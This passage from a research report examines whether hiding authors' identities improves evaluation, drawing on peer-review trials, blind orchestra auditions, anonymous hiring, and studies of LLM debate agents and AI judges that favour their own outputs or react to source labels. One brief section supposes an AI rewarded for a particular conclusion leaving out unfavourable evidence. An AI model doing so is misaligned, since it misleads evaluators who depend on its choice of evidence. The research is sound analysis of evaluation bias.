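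Leakage could hide the true size of masking's effect, since a reviewer who recognises the author is not really masked. One of the large early trials in medicine provides some evidence for this, as it found a small effect only among reviewers who had not guessed the authors. But when Nakamura and colleagues removed the scores from reviewers who had correctly identified the applicant, their estimates barely changed.

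Score gaps between groups can also persist when reviewers do not guess who wrote a proposal. *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, a 2019 working paper by Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, examined anonymous grant proposals to the Gates Foundation. Women's proposals received lower scores, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for wording. Women tended to use narrower, more technical words and men broader ones, and reviewers gave higher scores to proposals with broad words. The wording that earned higher scores did not predict better research afterwards, so the reviewers seem to have been rewarding a style, a preference that hiding names does not remove.

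### Whether masked reviewers choose better work

Most of these trials measure who gains and who loses when authors' names are hidden. To show that masking improves selection, researchers also need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers. The WSDM trial had no such measure. Tomkins and colleagues used the masked reviewers' ratings instead, so if names helped a reviewer recognise good work, their method would count that as favouritism. They acknowledge that single-blind reviewers may be using information that improves their judgment.

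Several medical trials measured the quality of the reviews. A meta-analysis that included three of the larger trials found that hiding names had no effect on review quality or rejection rates, but its estimates were imprecise and the studies it pooled differed a lot.

Pleskac and colleagues tracked what happened to the submissions. Among those accepted as talks, neither kind of review predicted the quality of the talk, the number of questions or the attendance, and neither did the authors' characteristics. Both kinds of rating predicted poster quality in a subset of submissions and eventual publication in the full set, about equally well. But a difference would be hard to detect among the accepted talks, because all of them had scored well and there were only 108. With that number, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.27 or higher. A difference between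 the two systems had to be about 0.35 among talks, or about 0.2 in the full set, to be detected. Masking could therefore have made selection modestly better or worse without the trial detecting it.

In the most informative test, run in late 2019, Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers for Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, to see authors' names or not. She then randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. Reviewers did not bid on submissions. They read only a title, a 300-word abstract and a two-page summary, and scored each submission from 1 to 10.

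Reviewers who saw names scored non-students' papers nearly a quarter of a standard deviation higher than students' papers. Masking shrank that gap by more than 60% and the gap between top-20 institutions and others by around 30%. With only masked reviews, the 12% gap in acceptance between students and non-students would have nearly disappeared. The gap in acceptance by institution narrowed significantly only when Uchida simulated a more selective conference.

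Five years later, she counted each paper's citations and checked whether it had been published. Scores from reviewers who couldn't see names predicted both about as well as scores from reviewers who could. The papers that masked reviewers would have chosen were about as good on average as those the other reviewers would have chosen, and she can rule out a difference of more than five citations, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

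A second experiment at the same conference suggests why. Reviewers predicted how each paper would fare and other things they might care about, such as how good the talk would be. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), Uchida's own summary, attributes the whole student gap to reviewers being too pessimistic about students' papers and expecting students to give worse talks. Neither cause explained the gap between institutions, which looks more like a simple preference for prestigious ones. The evidence for that preference is indirect, because it is the part of the gap that the model couldn't explain.

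At WSDM, where two masked reviewers' scores correlated at 0.38, the error in a single score had about 1.6 times the variance of quality. In the invented model of the previous section, this corresponds to an s of about 3.3, close to the row where knowing the source helped most. If Cosyne's reviewers were similarly unreliable, an unbiased reviewer with accurate beliefs might have gained a good deal from seeing names. Cosyne's reviewers did no better with names, which suggests that the useful information in a name and the errors it caused roughly cancelled out, or that names carried little information.

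Citations aren't a neutral measure of quality either. Readers of published papers see the names, and Nakamura and colleagues note that citation counts partly reflect co-authors' reputations. If established authors are cited more easily, the comparison favoured reviewers who preferred their papers, yet masked reviewers did just as well. Matching was also easier because Cosyne accepted about 60% of submissions. Many papers would have got in under either system, so the two selections had less room to differ in quality than they would at a journal that rejects 90% of submissions.

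These experiments could not test the effect on effort in Taylor and Yildirim's model, because authors finished their work before anyone assigned it to a condition. They do show that seeing authors' names changes whom reviewers favour, especially on the basis of prestige. In the two trials that tracked later outcomes across all submissions, hiding names did not measurably harm selection, but neither trial showed that it improved selection. A fairer distribution of acceptances is not evidence that the accepted work is better.

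## Evidence from blind auditions and anonymous hiring

The best-known case of masking comes from music, where most major American orchestras began to audition players behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse's *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), an economic study of the change, became a standard argument for hiding names elsewhere and helped to inspire a large Australian hiring trial. In that trial and an earlier French experiment, hiding names reduced the chances of some of the people it was meant to help.

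### How a screened audition works

An orchestra advertises a vacancy, and musicians send in a résumé and often a recording. Members of the orchestra use these to decide whom to hear in person. The live audition usually has preliminary, semifinal and final rounds. A committee of players judges the first two and can advance as many candidates as it likes. The conductor joins for the final, which usually ends in a hire.

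For a screened round, the orchestra hangs a heavy cloth that lets sound through, or puts up large room dividers, between the stage and the committee. The personnel manager gives each candidate a number and keeps the only list matching numbers to names. Each candidate plays set excerpts for five to ten minutes, and committee members write their ratings next to the number. The committee learns the names only after the last screened round.

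In a blind audition, the committee can still hear tuning, rhythm, tone and phrasing, but it can't see the player's face, sex, race or age, and it doesn't know the player's name, teacher or current job. In The Daily Princetonian's *Well worth conducting a study on orchestral bias* (2000), Rouse explained that the sound of heels on a wooden stage identifies a woman, and that silence can too, if the committee guesses that she has taken her shoes off. Some orchestras therefore lay a carpet, and in others the personnel manager walks across the stage to supply the missing footsteps.

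Musicians and personnel managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors in blind auditions who guess a player's identity are usually wrong. Players perform short set excerpts, which leave little room for a personal style. Academic reviewers who guess a paper's author, by contrast, are usually right. The evidence about jurors comes from interviews, and nobody tested their guesses.

The screen also covers only part of the process. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, give the example of a 2014 Metropolitan Opera Orchestra audition, for which 208 people sent résumés and 67 played in the preliminary round. About two-thirds of the applicants therefore never played behind the screen. Most orchestras also take the screen down for the final.

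### Comparing the same musicians with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, from the late 1950s to 1995. Their main sample had 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds, and they inferred most musicians' sex from their first names. Orchestras had adopted screens at different times and for different rounds, so Goldin and Rouse could compare rounds with and without screens.

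In the simplest comparison, women's success rate was on average 2.2 percentage points lower than men's in auditions with a screen in every round, but 0.6 points higher in other auditions. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens encouraged weaker female players to audition, which lowered the average, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they couldn't show this. Their argument that screens help women therefore depends on holding ability fixed.

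To do that, they compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. About a quarter of the musicians entered more than one audition, and some played the same kind of round both ways. The table gives the share of these musicians' performances that succeeded, meaning that the player advanced or, in the last two rows, won the job. In the last row, "screen" means a screen in every round.

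| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, followed by a semifinal | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
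| Whole audition | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

Women did better behind the screen in every row except the semifinal, where they did much worse. Some of the numbers are very small. The finals result compares four wins in 17 performances with a screen to two wins in 23 without one. If one of the four had lost and one more woman had won without a screen, the rates would have been 18% and 13%.

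Goldin and Rouse then fitted statistical models that allowed for the year, the instrument and the musician's earlier auditions. Relative to men, the screen raised women's chance of advancing from the first kind of preliminary round by about 11 percentage points and of winning a final by about 33 points, but lowered their chance of advancing from a semifinal by about 24 points. The standard errors were about 7, 18 and 13 points, so none of the estimates reaches the usual rough threshold for statistical significance, which is twice the standard error. The evidence that the screen hurt women in semifinals is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them in the other two rounds.

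Goldin and Rouse offer a possible reason for the reversal. Committees may want more women in the final but hesitate to promote a player after hearing her once. By the semifinal they have heard her twice, and they may favour her if they think she is good enough and can see who she is. If they are right, a screen blocks favouritism towards women as well as prejudice against them.

The effect on hiring is harder to measure because so few candidates win. Across all auditions, the estimated gain for women was about one percentage point, with a slightly larger standard error. Goldin and Rouse point out that even one point would matter. Suppose an orchestra hires one of 30 candidates at each audition. If 20% of candidates are women and women get 10% of the jobs, as they did before 1970, each woman's chance is about 1.7%. If women later make up 30% of candidates and get 35% of the jobs, each woman's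 chance is about 3.9%. A one-point gain from the screen would then account for nearly half of the 2.2-point rise, and about a third of the total increase in women's share of new hires.

The orchestras' published member lists show a similar pattern. Among 1,128 new players at 11 orchestras between 1970 and 1996, using a screen was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that a new player was a woman, equal to 30% of the rise in women's share of new players from 10% to 35%. But this estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, so plausible effects range very roughly from a 4-point fall to a 19-point rise.

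### The "50 percent" claim and its critics

People most often repeat the claim that the screen makes a woman 50% more likely to advance. That figure almost certainly comes from the first row of the table, since 28.6% is 1.48 times 19.3%. The claim appears in the abstract of Goldin and Rouse's 1997 working paper. In the 2000 version, it is missing from the abstract but remains in the conclusion, where it applies to "certain preliminary rounds".

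Later accounts often left out the restriction to auditions without a semifinal. Curt Rice's *Gender Equality* (2013) reports that a screen in the preliminary round alone makes a woman 50% more likely to reach the final. That is close to right for those auditions, where passing the preliminary round means reaching the final. For auditions with a semifinal, Goldin and Rouse's models estimated a preliminary effect near zero, with a very large standard error, and a negative semifinal effect. All the unscreened preliminary performances in the table came from a single orchestra, so the 50% may partly reflect how that orchestra's committees differed from the others.

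The study drew little public criticism for nearly two decades. In a 2019 blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen argued that its unadjusted results favour men, that its samples of repeat auditioners are too small to support any conclusion, and that only one of the eight tests in its main set of models passes the 5% threshold. That test has a p-value of 0.042, which rises to about 0.33 when multiplied by eight to correct for the number of tests. This correction is harsh because the eight tests are four rounds each analysed twice, but multiplying by four still gives 0.17, which is not significant.

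Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, complained that he couldn't work out where Goldin and Rouse got the 50%. Faye Flam's column in The Jakarta Post, *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), includes Goldin's reply that the figure covers only people who appeared in both kinds of audition, which matches the table. Flam adds that noisy data don't show that the screen had no effect. Gelman also thought that Pallesen's objections were not new. In a passage quoted in Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), he wrote that Goldin and Rouse were "pretty clear" about their paper's limitations. Their abstract does mention large standard errors and one persistent effect in the opposite direction.

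Given the criticism, the study is weak evidence that screens helped women in some rounds, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much. Goldin and Rouse pooled the three orchestras that changed their rules during the period and compared musicians with themselves at the same orchestra. The gain for women was about 4 points, with a standard error of 4. These orchestras hired few women before 1970 and many afterwards, and several conductors openly disparaged female players, so prejudice is plausible. But music schools were also producing more female graduates, and attitudes to working women were changing.

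Other researchers can't rerun the main analysis because the audition records are confidential. Fang and O'Flaherty instead used membership lists to test whether orchestras hired more Asian musicians after adopting screens. They studied eight orchestras whose adoption dates they could establish and identified Asian players by surname. Orchestras with screens hired about four times as many Asian players, after allowing for differences between orchestras and between years.

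This adds some support but has the same weakness. Screens added about half a player to an orchestra of around 100, and the four-fold ratio compares very small numbers. Unlike Goldin and Rouse, Fang and O'Flaherty did not allow each orchestra its own trend over time, so an orchestra that was already becoming more open when it adopted a screen could produce the same result. They also had no data on who auditioned, but they argue that if more Asian musicians applied because they expected a fair hearing, that also counts as a reduction in discrimination.

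### When anonymous applications hurt the people they were meant to help

The orchestra study was one reason the Australian government tested anonymous shortlisting on its own staff. In *Behavioural economics*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cites the audition curtain as an example of how people can protect their decisions from unconscious bias. *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial, in which more than 2,100 public servants from 15 agencies shortlisted applicants for a hypothetical senior job in their own agency. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read applications with or without identifying details.

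Offsetting Behaviour's *Flying blind* (2017) reports that removing identifying details from applications made women less likely to be selected. Michael Hiscox, the Harvard academic who oversaw the trial, had expected anonymous applications to put more women and people from ethnic minorities on the shortlist, but said, "We found the opposite." He urged caution, and the press reported that public service leaders would be told to pause their blind recruitment trials.

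The usual explanation is that the managers already favoured women. Christina Hoff Sommers, a prominent critic of the orchestra study, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that many senior managers knew sexism had once kept women out of top jobs and practised a mild form of affirmative action (quoted at length in Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring*, 2019). Goldin and Rouse had suggested the same explanation for the semifinals.

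The managers were not filling a real job, though, so favouring a woman on the shortlist had no consequences for them. People who suspect that researchers are studying bias may also take extra care to seem fair. Members of the team told BroadAgenda that the next step was to repeat the trial in real recruitment, and that other sectors might give different results. Because nobody was hired, the trial can't show whether the anonymous shortlists contained better candidates.

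*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment with real vacancies in France. The French public employment service invited firms to take part, then randomly gave each participating firm either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

One explanation the researchers give is that firms could refuse to take part, and those most inclined to discriminate had the least reason to agree. The participants were probably better disposed to minority candidates than the average firm, so anonymity mostly kept them from acting on that goodwill. A compulsory rule would also have covered hostile firms and might have had a different effect. Optional masking in peer review has a similar problem.

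The other explanation is that a name can change how a recruiter reads the rest of a résumé. Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in employment. A recruiter who can tell from the name that the applicant comes from a minority may attribute the gap to a hard job market and count it less heavily than the same gap in another résumé. Without the name, the recruiter counts the gap in full against everyone. If minority applicants do face more obstacles, anonymity makes the recruiter's reading of the gap less accurate.

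The earlier numerical model treated a source label as a separate clue, but in the French case the label also affected what the content meant. The same could happen with AI systems. "Probably" is weaker evidence of doubt from a system that hedges everything than from one that rarely hedges, and an evaluator who can't see the source can't adjust for this.

### What a jury can't hear

Critics of the screen argue that it hides things an orchestra needs to know. Fang and O'Flaherty quote Douglas Yeo, who played bass trombone in the Boston Symphony Orchestra from 1985 to 2012, explaining that orchestras don't want a virtuoso who can't adapt to playing in a group. Ten minutes of solo excerpts can't show whether a player can adapt. Years in a comparable orchestra would be some evidence of it, but the screen hides that experience.

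Members of the Vienna Philharmonic argued in the 1990s that a player's sex was relevant too, because women would cost more when the orchestra would have to hire substitutes during pregnancies. Goldin and Rouse checked this against membership lists of American orchestras. Women took 0.067 leaves a year and men 0.061, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women's leaves were about as long as men's, and women stayed in their orchestras for about as long. The screen may hide some useful information, but there is little sign that a player's sex is part of it.

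Defenders reply that orchestras can consider a player's career and ensemble playing at other stages. Orchestras read résumés before the audition, and many have the winner play in rehearsals and concerts before making a formal offer. Defenders also value the screen as a check on the conductor. Until the 1960s music directors hired and fired largely as they pleased, and according to Fang and O'Flaherty, orchestras introduced blind auditions partly to limit that power. The Music Salon (2019), a musician's blog, lists among the screen's justifications that it hides which players are the conductor's favourites, women or members of a minority.

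The same blog describes a case in which the screen failed. A Canadian flautist was the leading candidate in an audition for Canadian players, but the orchestra chose nobody. It then held an international audition behind a screen, which he won. The blogger concludes that the orchestra would have rejected the Canadian candidates however well they played. This is one musician's account of a friend, but it illustrates that a screen can hide which player is performing but not a fact that the jury already knows about everyone in the round.

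### Auditions as a model for judging AI arguments

A blind audition is a good model where an evaluator can observe quality directly. If a programmer asks several AI systems for the same small program and tests each version thoroughly, hiding the systems' names removes almost no useful information. The orchestra's committee is probably in a similar position, because its members are professionals and the orchestra mostly wants performances that sound good to them.

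An argument differs from an audition because the evaluator wants a true conclusion, and an excellent argument can have a false one. A juror can hear a wrong note, but a member of the hospital committee in the earlier example can't tell from the message that the drug also causes more serious bleeding. Hiding which system wrote the message is therefore a much greater loss to a committee that can't check the trial than hiding a player's identity is to an audition jury.

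Auditions also limit how candidates can influence the result. The orchestra chooses the excerpts, so a violinist who is weak in fast passages still has to play them. An AI arguing for a conclusion usually chooses its own evidence and can leave out whatever weakens its case. An organiser could copy the set excerpts by asking every system the same questions, such as how many patients bled. Players are also harder to recognise from set excerpts than AI systems are from text they write freely at any length.

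A musician who practices for years to please a jury mostly becomes a better musician, because the jury rewards good playing, but training an AI to please evaluators who can't check its claims doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

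## Hiding which AI system or which side produced an argument

When several AI agents debate a question, the prompt usually marks each earlier answer as the agent's own or another agent's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, deleted those marks and compared the results. They call this response anonymisation.

### Labels in a debate between AI agents

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, saw its own answer beside one other copy's answer, and then answered again. A majority vote decided the result. They tested five open models on graduate-level science, professional medicine, sentence completion and school maths. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and stronger models may react to labels differently.

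The study measured conformity and obstinacy when a pair of agents disagreed. Conformity is the share of disagreements after which an agent adopts its peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is the share after which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because an agent sometimes switches to a third answer.

An agent might follow its peer because it finds the peer's answer more plausible or because the answer carries the peer's label. To separate these, the researchers model an agent as drawing its answer at random from a weighted list. Each possible answer starts with a belief weight, which represents how plausible the agent finds it. Seeing an answer in the debate adds a further weight to it, and the size of that addition depends on the label. Let a_own and a_peer be the belief weights on the two answers, w_own and w_peer the weights that the labels add, and T the total of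 all the weights on all answers after the update. Then:

conformity = (a_peer + w_peer) / T

obstinacy = (a_own + w_own) / T

conformity − obstinacy = (a_peer − a_own) / T + (w_peer − w_own) / T

The part with the a's is the difference in belief, and the part with the w's is the effect of the labels. If the labels have no effect, w_peer equals w_own and the part with the w's is zero.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The agent's beliefs give its own answer a weight of 3 and its peer's a weight of 2, and the labels add 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's. Without labels, the agent can't treat the answers differently based on their source, so it adds 2 to each.

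| Prompt | Total weight on own answer | Total weight on peer's answer | Obstinacy | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Without labels | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5/9 | 4/9 |

The belief term is −1/9 in both rows. The label term is +2/9 in the first row, enough to make the agent lean towards an answer it finds less plausible.

Without labels, an agent won't favour its own answer every time. When two copies of a model disagree, either copy may hold the answer that the model finds more plausible, so the belief terms should cancel over many disagreements, and the average gap between conformity and obstinacy should be close to zero.

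The results roughly fit this prediction. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer. In the other two, they pushed Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model towards its own answer, on medicine and on maths. The gap between how often a model adopted its peer's answer and how often it kept its own was largest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the medical questions. With labels, it adopted its peer's answer after 80% of disagreements and kept its own after 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, so the gap fell from 60.8 to 2.4 percentage points. Across all 20 combinations, the average absolute gap fell from about 23 points to 7, though it grew slightly in four.

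Labels may not explain the whole change. The standard prompt puts the agent's own answer first, then asks it to update its response in light of the other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt lists both answers in random order and describes both as agents' opinions. An agent might read the standard wording as a request to move towards the others' answers. The experiment can't distinguish deference to a peer from compliance with the prompt, though a developer can fix both by rewriting the prompt.

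### What masking cost in corrected errors

Masking can keep an agent that defers too readily from abandoning right answers, but it can also keep the agent from correcting wrong ones. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate at which agents gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but it also cut the rate at which agents with a wrong answer adopted a peer's right one by 14.9%.

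Whether masking is worthwhile depends on how often agents corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones without it. When copies of one model disagree, about as many agents should have a right answer to lose as have one to gain. On these percentages, masking therefore leaves more agents with the right answer unless corrections were originally more than about four times as common as abandoned right answers.

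The paper's appendix includes a case where the label led an agent to the wrong answer. A seven-month-old baby on cow's-milk formula has persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. One agent correctly chose temporary lactase deficiency, which makes milk sugar hard to digest. Its peer also argued that lactose was the likely problem but inconsistently chose fructose intolerance. With labels, the first agent repeated its correct reasoning, noted its peer's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without labels, an agent reading the same two answers compared the explanations and kept the correct answer.

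Yet the accuracy of the final vote hardly changed in the three models for which the researchers report it. They offer a proof that this should happen. In their mathematical model, copies that draw answers from the same beliefs don't become more accurate on average by hearing each other, whatever weights the labels add, and hiding labels supplies no new evidence. The proof leaves out an agent's ability to recognise a better argument, which is the main reason for holding a debate. A vote among five agents can also hide changes in individual answers.

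They also looked at five science questions where an agent kept a correct answer with labels but lost it without them. In four, the agent gave the answers equal weight and ended up with a wrong one. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer. A bad argument can therefore mislead an agent with weak judgment whether or not the agent knows who made it.

### When one agent knows more

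The debating agents were copies of one model, so the peer label carried no information about which agent was more likely to be right, which justifies calling the label term a bias. But when agents differ in ability, an evaluator should give some sources more weight.

Suppose one agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its peer 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the peer is right about 86% of the time. An agent that can't judge the arguments can match that rate if it knows which answer came from the stronger peer, but it can only guess if the answers are unlabelled.

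Choi and colleagues tried to test this loss by giving copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model different personas, including a doctor and a generic "super-intelligent" assistant, and rerunning the medical questions. Without labels, conformity to the doctor fell from 52% to 35%, and conformity to the assistant from 64% to 43%. Both fell by about a third, and the researchers conclude that masking did not affect the doctor disproportionately.

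This is a weak test, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The doctor and the assistant each scored about 80% on the questions when working alone, so masking their identities hid no real difference in expertise. The standard prompt printed in the paper labels answers only as the agent's own or another agent's. If the researchers used it here, no agent knew which peer was the doctor, even in the labelled debates. The published rates also match fractions as small as 12 of 23 and 9 of 14, so they may be based on very few disagreements. A better test would pair a weak model with a much stronger one and name the stronger one in the labelled condition.

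### Whether AI judges favour their own work

Developers often use one model to grade outputs from several models, including itself. Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to score its own outputs above those of other models. A higher score is correct if the judge's own outputs are better.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

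Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, more than a point, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how severe each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

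Other work also finds that raw comparisons exaggerate self-preference. According to a summary by Chae and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling which answer is better. On one set of maths problems, the paper's correction cut the measured self-preference of five open models by at least 59%, though three Qwen models still favoured their own answers by 8 to 19 percentage points.

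Self-preference may survive masking when judges read prose. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three current models write 90 texts and then score them all. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored text from its own family 0.34 points higher on a ten-point scale than expected from its severity and the writer's general quality, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's text 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's text 0.28 points lower than expected. The judges saw no source label, so the cause must lie in the text. They may have recognised their own style, or they may apply the same idea of good writing when they write and when they judge. In either case, masking the source would not remove the preference.

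### How a stated author changes an AI judge's verdict

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled as its own and once as another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and the true author made no measurable difference. Six judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than they had blind, and lower under the other label.

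The researchers repeated the test on research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten and novelty scores by slightly more, but lowered feasibility scores. A label can therefore change which strengths a judge finds in a text as well as the overall score it gives.

The labels in these experiments named no model, so reputation can't explain the effect. Systems that ask a model to improve its previous answer create the same situation. A developer who wants an impartial assessment can drop the phrase "your previous answer" from the prompt and present the text as a draft from an unnamed writer. Chae and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that withholding the label reliably removes the bias across settings.

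A filename alone can change the score an AI judge gives a document. Popov took four documents he had written without AI help and asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to score the writing, changing only the filename. One version had a neutral name, two had human first names and three had the names of AI systems. On average across nearly 11,000 scores, AI names lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20 relative to the human and neutral names, and raised Claude's by 0.12.

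The effects on some documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored a model exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini scored files from "Chen" an average of 0.05 points below files from "Sergey", but the difference ranged from 0.35 points lower on the book extract to 0.24 points higher on the exam answer.

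In the invented model earlier in this report, a label shifts every estimate by a fixed b. If the shift varies, it adds the average of b² to the squared error, so opposite shifts don't cancel. Gemini's typical shift between the two names was about 0.22 points, which adds well over ten times as much squared error as a constant shift of 0.05 would. An organiser also can't correct a varying bias by adding a fixed amount to the scores, but masking can remove it without anyone having to measure it.

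In the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored files with AI names about 0.1 points below files with human names. The part of the label effect that was constant across documents accounted for a little under two-thirds of its variance for GPT and Gemini, but less than a fifth for Claude. The pattern in this larger set is similar to the one in the small sample of four documents by one person.

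Label effects also depend on the setting. Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. When he had Claude score one document in another software environment, the neutral version averaged 5.6 instead of 3.6, and 4.8 when he uploaded the file. These differences are larger than any label effect he found, though he checked only one model and one document.

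*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) studied political and health topics, where a stated author might matter more. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, then rated how far they agreed with each one under ten descriptions of its source. In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics.

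Telling a model that it had written a statement lowered its agreement with the statement in three of the four cases. Chae and colleagues found the opposite effect on scores for creative work. The tasks differ, since a model can rate a statement as well made and still disagree with it, and the four models are older. Still, an organiser can't assume a label will have the same effect on a new task as on the last one.

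### People who know that a text came from an AI

The evidence on people is also mixed. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reviews a study whose participants were less willing to follow medical advice when they believed an AI had produced it, but also cites work finding that people overtrust medical answers from AI. The subtitle of *Label Over Logic?* (2026) states that source cues bias people's judgments of fallacies more than they bias language models'.

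Willingness to follow advice is also a poor measure of whether a label helps, because distrusting an AI's advice helps a patient only when the advice is bad. The label "AI" is very broad. It covers both GPT-4o and systems released two years later, so a reader who learned to distrust the older model may carry that distrust over to a much more reliable one. Naming the exact system and giving its record on similar questions would be more useful than either the broad label or no label.

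### What an evaluator loses by not knowing the side

The hospital committee in the earlier example might know which system wrote the message without knowing that the hospital had told the system to argue for adoption. That instruction affects how much the committee should infer from the system's conclusion.

Suppose an AI that can choose which of two answers to defend picks the right one 90% of the time, while an evaluator judging alone is right 75% of the time. The AI chooses in half of the cases, and a coin flip decides in the other half. The evaluator's own judgment is equally accurate in both halves.

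| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Best response | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows in each case whether the AI chose its side | Follow the AI when it chose, otherwise use own judgment | 82.5% |
| Knows the coin is used half the time, but not in which cases | Always use own judgment | 75% |
| Wrongly assumes that the AI always chose | Always follow the AI | 70% |

Across all cases, the AI defends the right answer only 70% of the time, so an evaluator who can't tell which cases are which does best to ignore its conclusion, even though that conclusion is valuable in half of the cases. An evaluator who doesn't know about the coin does worse than one with no AI.

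Knowing which side an adviser is on also changes how an evaluator should interpret an omission. The message to the hospital did not mention bleeding. Suppose 30% of drugs like this one have a serious side effect, and an adviser who knew of one would mention it 90% of the time if neutral but only 10% of the time if arguing for adoption. If a message mentions no side effect, the chance that the drug has one is about 4% when the adviser is neutral and about 28% when the adviser is an advocate. A committee that mistook the advocate for a neutral adviser might not look up the bleeding figures.

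Knowing which side an AI is arguing for can make its admissions more credible. If an AI assigned to argue for adopting a drug mentions that the drug increases bleeding, the committee has a strong reason to believe it, because the fact hurts the AI's case. Without knowing the side, the committee might read it as a routine caution.

Evaluators sometimes infer from the source which side a speaker is on, and then draw the wrong conclusion. In one example from Germani and Spitale, DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the prompt attributed it to "a person", and 0% when it attributed the same words to "a person from China". The stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. But a statement that goes against the speaker's expected position often deserves more attention, since loyalty to a side can't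 explain it. Masking the nationality would have prevented the mistake.

The effect of rewarding an AI is less clear-cut than that of assigning it a side. An AI trained to win debates might still choose its own side, and if true answers are easier to defend, its choice is some evidence of which answer is true. An AI rewarded for one particular conclusion, such as the sale of its developer's product, would argue for it whether or not it was true, so the evaluator should treat that conclusion as an assigned one. Both kinds of reward encourage the AI to leave out unfavourable evidence.

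The setup of a debate can also hide doubts. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025), five models wrote short cases for opposite answers to questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large circle of friends is better than a few close ones. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and made sure that each case conceded nothing. This is a sensible way to keep the comparison clear, but a reader who didn't know about the critic might take the lack of concessions as a sign of confidence.

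Radharapu and colleagues also found that AI judges of debates tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating. If a judge's verdict mostly repeats its initial view, information about the sides will do little to change the verdict. The experiment did not vary whether judges knew that the positions were assigned, so how much that knowledge affects real judges is still unknown.

Hiding which side an AI was assigned to argue may help evaluators judge its evidence fairly. A committee told that an AI was instructed to argue for adoption may dismiss a genuine trial result along with the rest of the message. The assignment doesn't make a citation false, and a committee that can look up the trial loses little by not knowing which side the AI was assigned. Knowing the assignment matters most when an evaluator has to rely on the AI's choice of evidence. In a two-sided debate, the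 evaluator can usually work out that each AI has a position to defend, and each AI has a reason to supply what the other leaves out.

### Recognising a model from its text

An evaluator may be able to work out which AI produced a text even after the label is removed, just as reviewers can guess a manuscript's author. The story-ingredient experiment shows that a model can be identifiable even when it writes nothing. Ten models only picked from sentences someone else had written, but each had characteristic preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection far more often than chance.

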